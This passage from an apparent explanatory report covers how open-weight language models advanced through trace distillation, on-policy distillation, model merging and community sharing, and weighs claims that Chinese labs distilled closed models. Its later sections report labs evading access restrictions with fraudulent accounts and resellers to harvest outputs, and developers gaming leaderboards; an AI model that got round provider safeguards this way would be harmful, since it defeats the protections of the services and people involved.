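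Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had seen so much reasoning in pre-training that fine-tuning only activated an existing ability, much as Zhou and colleagues had argued about chat. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, states this more firmly. This explanation fits the fact that only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer. If the traces were teaching mathematical facts, so many errors should have done more harm.

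But activation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% with 800 times as many examples. The s1 results are noisy, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. A model trained on all 59,000 traces scored 53.3%, one problem more than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. A model trained on 1,000 random traces scored 36.7%, so careful selection probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

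The team later replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's in a version called s1.1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts.

### Which questions, and which teacher?

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) tested each choice in building such a data set separately, in more than 1,000 experiments. In each experiment, the researchers usually changed one step, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

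The source of the questions made the largest difference. The best source of programming questions gave an average score of 38.8, and the worst gave 21.6. Using the best 16 programming sources instead of the best two lowered the average from 41.3 to 36.4. In programming and mathematics, choosing questions that another model rated as hard or answered at length added roughly four to six points over choosing at random. Variety in the answers could replace some variety in the questions, so the final recipe used 16 reasoning traces per question.

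Discarding wrong answers brought no clear gain. For mathematics, filtering by GPT's check of the answers gave an average of 40.0, while a random selection of the same size gave 41.6. Perhaps filtering removes the hardest problems, where the teacher fails most often, or a trace with a wrong ending still contains plenty of useful steps. Checkable answers seem to help mainly in reinforcement learning, where the check supplies the reward, and may hardly matter for fine-tuning on traces.

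Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance questions, but students that learned mathematics from QwQ averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for those that learned it from R1. Students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged only 30.6. QwQ's traces may have been easier for the student to follow because both models belong to the Qwen family, but the experiment didn't test this.

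Lambert has since seen the same problem. He writes on his Substack, natolambert, that the leading open projects have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model nobody expected. A developer who buys traces from the top-ranked closed model therefore won't necessarily get the best student. Lambert adds that good questions are often harder to get than good answers.

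Guha and colleagues scaled up their recipe to 1.2 million examples, all with QwQ as the teacher. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, against 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B. They also report a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but this depends on their measurement of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had measured the same model at 49.1%, which would cut the lead to less than five points.

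### Olmo 3: a complete public recipe

The Allen Institute built Olmo 3 by combining distilled traces with the other methods, and published every stage of the process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. To make the reasoning version, they fine-tuned it on long traces, applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and finished with RLVR. Every stage improved the model, and they found that DPO improved its reasoning beyond what fine-tuning alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

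The process took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, 47 for the base model and nine for post-training, and cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A later version with more reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 78.1% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen of the same size, which was fine-tuned only on reasoning traces, scored 56.3%. The base models differ, so reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole difference.

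Publishing the data also helps address a weakness in the evidence for RLVR. Most studies start from open-weight models whose training data is secret. If that data included the test problems, almost any further training might lead the model to recall the answers, and researchers have found cases where meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed problems that overlapped with earlier training data before they trained the version with RLVR directly from the base model.

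### On-policy distillation

Training on a teacher's traces has a built-in flaw. The student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation that its training didn't cover, and this can happen many times in a trace thousands of tokens long.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the mismatch between training and use. The student also gets much more information than it would from RLVR, which gives only one score for a whole attempt.

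At each position in the student's text, let qᵢ be the student's probability for token i and pᵢ the teacher's. The loss at that position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The usual method, used for example in *Nash-MOPD* (2026), averages the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher over all the tokens the student wrote. Reverse KL weights the difference between the two models' log-probabilities by the student's probabilities, whereas training on the teacher's text weights it by the teacher's.

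Take the text "The capital of Tanzania is" again, with the teacher's probabilities at 0.90 for Dodoma, 0.09 for Dar es Salaam and 0.01 for Arusha. Suppose the student gives them 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. Its loss is

0.40 log(0.40/0.90) + 0.59 log(0.59/0.09) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.01) = −0.32 + 1.11 + 0 = 0.79

If training moves the student to 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, the loss drops to 0.01. The training software can also estimate the loss from the tokens the student wrote. When the student writes "Dar es Salaam", the score is log(0.09/0.59), or −1.88, so training makes that token less probable. The score for "Dodoma" is log(0.90/0.40), or +0.81, so training makes it more probable.

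Reverse KL suits a small student that can't reproduce everything the teacher might write. A student that always answers "Dodoma" has a reverse loss of only log(1/0.90), about 0.11. In the ordinary direction its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to answers the teacher sometimes produces. Reverse KL lets a student concentrate on one good way of solving a problem, though its answers lose some variety.

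On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, and closed services mostly withhold them. A closed model can still grade a finished attempt, but that gives a single grade for the whole text, and paying a top model to grade millions of attempts would be expensive. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the student's text through it and read off all the probabilities. The teacher and student also need compatible tokens, as *SAIL* (2026) notes, which favours two models from the same family. Developers who use this method therefore have a technical reason to prefer open-weight teachers, even when a closed model is stronger.

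### Several teachers for one student

By 2026, developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialist models they had trained themselves. A model trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics, then programming, then conversation may lose some of its earlier skill at each step. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the developer trains a separate specialist in each field. One student then answers questions from all the fields, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each answer.

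Xiaomi used this for MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student matched or beat its strongest teacher in most fields. For its successor, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a reward for the outcome:

A = A_distillation + α·A_outcome

The first term measures how well the student's token agrees with the teacher, the second depends on how good the whole answer is, and α sets the balance between them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that the second term keeps the student from being limited by any one teacher. Xiaomi also included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to keep the student from drifting on questions where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior.

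Balancing the fields is difficult. *Nash-MOPD* points out that averaging over tokens gives more weight to fields with long answers. If half the questions are mathematics with 8,000-token answers and half are simple instructions with 500-token answers, mathematics accounts for 94% of the loss. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) notes that the student also learns some fields faster than others. Other researchers have tried changing the mix of questions during training, and *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has teachers from other fields assess the same answer, so that learning one skill does less damage to another. That researchers have proposed so many fixes suggests the method is useful but far from settled.

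Two further variants depend even more on access to weights, and neither needs a closed model. *Latent-MOPD* trains the student to match some of the teacher's internal activations as well as its probabilities. In self-distillation, which *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists as a main direction of research, one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher copy receives extra context or feedback.

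### What distilled students lack

The Olmo 3 report compares two models built on the same Qwen base. Alibaba gave one its ordinary post-training, and DeepSeek trained the other on R1's examples.

| Test | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
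| PopQA (recall of less common facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The distilled model reasons far better but is much worse at conversation and at following precise instructions, partly because DeepSeek gave it no preference training. The evidence that it recalls facts less well is weaker. PopQA fell by just over a point while MMLU rose, probably because many MMLU questions reward reasoning. Recall is a bigger problem for the smallest students. At about two bits per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can store less than 400 megabytes of information, whatever traces it is trained on.

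Contest problems also make distilled models look better than they are. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.3% on AIME 2024 in the Olmo tests but 56.3% on the 2025 problems, which appeared after its release. Olmo 3.1 fell by only 2.5 points, though it came out later and its training data could have included discussions of the 2025 contest. DeepSeek removed training text that shared long word sequences with the tests, but acknowledges this can't catch paraphrases. A high mathematics score is also weak evidence of ability in other subjects. The s1 model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, 56.7% to 44.6%, but lost on GPQA Diamond, 59.6% to 73.3%.

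Reasoning traces helped much less with agentic work, where even R1, the teacher, was weak. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0%, but on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Claude was slightly ahead, at 50.8% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because these take so long to check. R1 also couldn't use search engines or calculators.

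Training on recorded traces also works less well for agents than for math. A trace contains the results of the teacher's actions, and once the student runs a different command, it gets a different result. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student carries out the task itself. In *SAIL*, a system for scientific agents, the specialist scores the tokens the student wrote but ignores the text the tools returned. The specialist needs the skill first, however, and Xiaomi's specialists learned theirs through reinforcement learning. For agents, that requires environments where a model can act and a program can check the result. Lambert considers building tasks with good environments among the hardest parts of post-training.

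## How did sharing and community work speed progress?

Open models improved faster because people could start from each other's weights, data and methods instead of repeating the work. Hobbyists did much to make models cheap to run and easy to adapt, while universities and companies trained most of the models that were more capable than earlier ones.

### The LLaMA leak and the Google memo

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers. By 3 March someone had leaked them. Meta's licence still ruled out commercial use, but anyone could now experiment with a capable base model.

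Two months later an internal Google memo leaked too. A Google researcher had written it to warn colleagues that open developers were overtaking them. The newsletter SemiAnalysis printed the text on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), after confirming that it was genuine, though the editors disagreed with it. The memo included a timeline of open models since LLaMA:

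| Date in 2023 | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, though very slowly | Artem Andreenko |
| 13 March | Alpaca appears, along with code that repeats its training in hours on one gaming card | Stanford; Eric Wang wrote the code |
| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a MacBook, with 4-bit weights | Georgi Gerganov |
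| 25 March | GPT4All gathers several models in one place | Nomic, a company |
| 28 March | Cerebras trains GPT-style models from scratch, so developers have an alternative to LLaMA | Cerebras, a chip company |
| 28 March | LLaMA-Adapter teaches LLaMA to follow instructions and read images in an hour, by training 1.2 million parameters | Academic researchers |
| 30 March | Vicuna | LMSYS |
| 3 April | Koala, a chatbot trained on freely available data for $100 | Berkeley |
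| 15 April | Open Assistant publishes a chatbot and the human conversations and ratings behind it | Volunteers |

LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March, less than four weeks after the leak, although the memo dates it to 19 March. Individuals got LLaMA running on small computers and made it cheaper to train, but most of the new models came from universities and companies. Open Assistant was the main exception.

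The memo's author argued that cheap, fast work of this kind would beat size. An adapter for a popular model cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, and people could stack one on top of another. If n people each contribute an adapter of rank r, the combined matrix is

W = W₀ + Σᵢ (α/r)·BᵢAᵢ

Together, n adapters of rank r can produce an update of rank up to n·r, so 512 adapters of rank 8 could in principle change a 4096 by 4096 matrix in every direction. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch, by contrast, discards every improvement people have added to the old one. The author expected these accumulated improvements to help small models overtake large ones, and advised Google to publish some small models of its own.

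Separately trained adapters can interfere with one another, which weakens this argument, because each corrects the original weights without accounting for the others. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that the adapters contain much knowledge. The memo's author relied mainly on chat ratings in believing that the best small models were already almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, gives the memo's figures, for which GPT-4 graded 13-billion-parameter models against ChatGPT. LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% two weeks later, and Vicuna 92% a week after that. Later in May, Gudibande and colleagues showed that such ratings could hide large gaps in knowledge.

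### How the memo's predictions turned out

The memo was right that small models and local use would spread. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT and found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of downloads. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of model repositories (folders where people publish models) on Hugging Face grew by 21.5%. The number using GGUF, a file format for running models locally, grew by 464%, according to 华尔街见闻.

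The memo's author wrongly expected the future to lie in models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Open developers went on to build much larger ones, including Kimi K3, which has 140 times that many. Larger models still perform better. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best model that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below.

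Companies with closed models have more computing power, and they also kept the lead. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by blind votes in which people choose between two answers. Closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic took the first ten places in its ranking for 16 to 22 November, as reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, came 22nd. It was 39 Elo points behind the leader, so voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The gap was much larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13%, and most open models scored below 10%, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

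The memo's author also asked who would pay for a restricted model when a free one was just as good. Many developers still do. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on a lack of good deployment tools. But the memo's author was right to expect pressure on prices. The price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months, although better hardware and software also contributed.

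### Running models at home

Most sharing happens on the Hub, Hugging Face's website. Developers upload weights, data sets and small demonstration apps there, and anyone can load them with a few lines of code. Developers who build on an existing model can tag it as the parent, which lets others trace whole families of models.

Gerganov's program, llama.cpp, made many of these models usable without a graphics card. To write each token, a computer has to read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights from memory, and on a laptop this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so a laptop that reads 100 GB per second can write at most about 7 tokens per second at 16 bits and about 28 at 4 bits.

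Volunteers do most of the conversion of models into GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, because few of the ten leading model families come with official GGUF files. People download Qwen models in this format about 39.6 million times a month, according to 华尔街见闻. By the end of July 2026, there was also a GGUF version of Kimi K3. Models as large as Kimi K3 are still far too big for one laptop, but some enthusiasts split them across several machines.

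### Shared data and gamed leaderboards

Projects also reuse each other's data sets. Dettmers and colleagues trained their chatbot Guanaco on some of Open Assistant's conversations within weeks of their release, and the Allen Institute included some in Tülu 3's training data the following year. The institute published that data with its training code and evaluation tools, so other groups could apply the same method to their own base models. The OpenThoughts team also published its reasoning examples, which saved others from repeating its experiments.

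People use leaderboards to decide which models to build on, and this gives developers a reason to game them. The crudest way is to train on the test questions. A less obvious way is to enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. On Arena, a new model with about 5,000 votes has a margin of error of ±9 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the best of ten equally good versions will on average score

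1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 7 points

too high, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard bell curve. Seven more points would have moved the tenth-placed model in the November ranking up to fifth.

In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from a version tuned for conversation rather than the weights it had published. Arena voters also tend to favor long, well-formatted answers, so since May 2025 Arena has adjusted its main ranking for style by default.

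### Merging models

Averaging two models that share a base is the simplest way to merge them. A more flexible method uses task vectors. If θ₀ is the base model's list of parameters and θ_A is a fine-tuned version, the task vector is the change that fine-tuning made:

τ_A = θ_A − θ₀

To combine models A and B, a developer adds both changes to the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = ½, this is the plain average. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a version tuned for mathematics and 0.47 in a version tuned for Japanese. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03. Adding both in full gives 0.53, while averaging gives 0.515. Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on a test.

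Merging depends on the shared base. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so the two versions still store their abilities in similar ways. Models trained separately from random numbers may store the same ability in different places, and averaging them usually produces a useless model. Even with a shared base, changes can conflict, as the +0.06 and −0.03 do here. Some merging methods therefore drop the smallest changes and, where the remaining ones have opposite signs, keep only those in the stronger direction.

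In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged three descendants of Mistral 7B, one tuned for Japanese and two for mathematics. On school mathematics problems written in Japanese, the three scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. Sakana's software tried many mixtures, varying the proportions from layer to layer, and the best scored 52.0%. Merging gave one model both skills, but the original models had to have those skills already. Large laboratories merge models too. Meta averaged several versions of Llama 3 at each stage of post-training.

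### What do three million models add?

By December 2026 the Hub held more than 3 million public models, including over 170,000 built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网. Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised by 华尔街见闻, found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 of the 2.96 million repositories, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

The exact shares are uncertain. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) said that about half of the site's models had fewer than 200 downloads. The site then had a little over 2 million models. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, so even if every model added later had stayed below 200, the share would have risen only to about two-thirds by the summer. The two reports must have used different counting methods, but both show that downloads were heavily concentrated.

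Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that the Hub counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds thousands of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers adds one. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, compared with 2.05 billion for the whole Qwen family.

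Company figures can be higher still. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives that month. Some of the difference may come from models on other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count.

Many derivatives add no new ability. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, according to Constellation Research. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories. Lambert and Brand tried to filter out such uploads by excluding format conversions and models with five or fewer downloads. Qwen still accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so its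 lead doesn't come only from repackaging.

Other projects serve people whom large companies overlook. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that runs offline on East African farmers' phones and diagnoses diseased cassava leaves. Scientists also published about 14,800 scientific models on the Hub between January and 20 November 2026, up from about 6,200 in the same period of 2025. Such models can be very valuable to their users without improving the best open models.

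Hobbyists and small groups play a large role in distributing models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models. Drawing on that research, Hugging Face reports that independent developers' models rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from around 70% to 37%. But these developers mostly quantise, adapt and redistribute base models that companies trained.

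The large gains in ability, such as those of DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3, needed far more computing power than hobbyists can afford. Without such models, hobbyists would have had much less to adapt. Their conversions and tools let far more people use the models, and some of those people found faults or built something new.

### Why companies publish weights

According to the Google memo, Meta was the one clear winner from LLaMA's leak, because people all over the world were improving its architecture for free and it could put their work into its own products. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg gave another reason for releasing models openly, writing that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform and that selling access to models wasn't its business.

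Meta didn't keep this free labour, though. Its models' share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. Developers can switch base models whenever a better one comes out, so a company has to keep publishing good ones to hold their attention. Meta returned in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local use.

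Alibaba's open Qwen models support its cloud business. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's approach as an ecosystem and infrastructure strategy, with models in many sizes and for many tasks. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* explains that developers who adopt the models build more derivatives, which attract more users, and that Alibaba offers the models to businesses through its cloud in markets such as Southeast Asia and Africa. Alibaba has also said it intends to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026).

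DeepSeek's reasons are less obviously commercial. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that closed models offer only a temporary advantage, and that publishing research earns respect and helps attract talented people. DeepSeek sells API access, but it has released its largest models under the MIT licence, which lets competitors host them and charge for the service without paying DeepSeek. Permissive licences are common among Chinese developers. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% used the MIT licence or the similarly permissive Apache 2.0, compared with 29% of American models of that size.

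Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, so it gains when more people run models. It and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Hugging Face says that many of these models are optimised for their publisher's own chips and partly serve to demonstrate that hardware. Amazon, which rents out computing power, released its first open-weight model in December. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, says in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* that open models may bring work to a company's cloud and hardware, but that how much lasting revenue will follow is still uncertain.

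### How methods spread between laboratories

When one laboratory publishes a method, others can use and improve it. DeepSeek described its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in early 2024 and used it for R1 a year later. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. It discards problems on which every attempt gets the same reward, because they give GRPO no training signal, and draws new ones until each batch is full. In their tests, this change alone raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42% to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps. The Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, then adopted DAPO's filtering method for Olmo 3, building on the work of both Chinese companies.

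Model designs spread in the same way. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the architecture DeepSeek had published for V3, with more experts and fewer attention heads. This spared Moonshot the great expense of testing every part of a new design.

Academic researchers also contribute methods, and they mostly work with open models. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, all leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网.

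Closed companies can read all these papers too. The Google memo's author wanted the company to learn from open developers, particularly about LoRA, which Google's fine-tuning service now uses. Closed companies say little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't measure how much else they have borrowed. Ideas also leave these companies when staff change jobs. The memo's author assumed that competitors knew everything Google knew, because Google's researchers kept leaving to join them.

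Closed companies can use the methods that open laboratories publish without publishing their own, and they can apply those methods with more computing power. Sharing therefore helps open laboratories keep up more than it helps them overtake closed companies.

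## How much of the progress came from copying closed models?

Training on closed models' outputs in breach of the owners' terms probably saved several Chinese developers time and computing power, especially when they wanted a skill their own models lacked. In September 2026, three US agencies went further, claiming that this unauthorised distillation is the core of how those companies build AI. The public evidence doesn't support that claim, and some of the dates the agencies gave don't fit it. How much the companies relied on distillation matters for open-weight models in general, because they publish most of the best ones.

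### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a letter to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. In passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI added that Chinese companies bought access from unauthorised resellers and had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to longer processes in which they generate data, clean it and then train on preferences.

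Google complained the same day about a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Anthropic published much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories. The last column shows the new counts for four of them, from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

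| Developer | Count from February or June 2026 | Count from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, June and July |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added together. Some of the growth may also come from better detection.

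All of these figures are one company's counts of traffic on its own service. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that favours a strong American lead in AI, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that the February and June figures are allegations nobody has independently verified. Anthropic explained that it reached them by comparing network addresses and request metadata, tracing some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

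These details are specific, and OpenAI and Google described similar activity, so there is little reason to doubt that the practice is widespread. It is much harder to tell from traffic how much the practice helped. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports export controls on chips, and it argued in the February post that Chinese advances don't show that the controls have failed, because those advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities.

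### The agencies' advisory and the replies

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further than Anthropic had. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of such campaigns and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on getting data from American models.

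The agencies base their "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because requests to a model are cheap compared with training one, so a company might well send millions of them for a modest benefit.

China's government rejected the allegations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on the September counts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In July, Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This may be true, but a company can design a better architecture and still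 use Claude's outputs in post-training.

Critics of the American companies point out that these companies also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. This is relevant to whether the companies' complaint about distillation is fair, but not to how much distillation contributed to the progress of open-weight models.

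### Do the dates fit?

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those models existed.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
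| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't match the name of any OpenAI model. Eight of the remaining ten came out after R1, including three that came out after mid-2025, when the campaign supposedly ended.

The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek kept those names for its updates, including a revised R1 in May 2025. Most of the list would then be possible, but it would no longer help to explain the original R1, which caused the alarm.

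GPT-4o was the stronger of the models that were definitely available in time, but R1 far outscored it at contest mathematics. GPT-4o could have helped with writing or conversation, but R1 can hardly have learned to reason from it. OpenAI's o1 is the obvious candidate for that, but it isn't on the list. Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI's complaint about R1 was that DeepSeek had obtained hidden reasoning traces by manipulating the API. The agencies may have unpublished evidence of this.

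The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June 2026 and shut the model off three days later because of the export order. Moonshot released K3 in July. Lambert writes on natolambert that, given this timeline, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

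Moonshot could have added some Fable data near the end of K3's training, even with only a few weeks to do it. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can take less than an hour, as it did for s1, and MiniMax switched teachers within a day. A large effect is less likely, because a model of K3's size goes through a long course of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Moonshot would have had to fit that into the same few weeks.

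Anthropic's own account gives the agencies little support on this point. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that only one of the company's distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That may well be the case Infobae described, in which Z.ai targeted Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences harder to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, mostly to Opus models. However, the report presents selected cases, and the agencies could have seen traffic through other hosts that Anthropic did not.

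The models Moonshot allegedly distilled also include GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly. The agencies may have listed every model that appeared in their evidence, regardless of what it contributed. This doesn't mean the campaigns didn't happen, but it makes the advisory a poor guide to which capabilities came from which models.

### How much training data is that?

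Lambert estimated how much text the February campaigns could have produced. He left out DeepSeek's small share and assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The SFT data for Olmo 3, which he helped build, was about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies could have collected roughly 8 to 20 times as much. He considers a tenfold increase over Olmo's data set very reasonable for a serious developer and grants that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

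The estimate is closer to an upper bound on the amount of training data than to a measurement of it. Developers use much of what they buy to filter and rewrite data they already have, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Alibaba, according to Anthropic, also used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model design. When a model works as an agent, each new request usually repeats the conversation so far, so a token count includes the same text many times.

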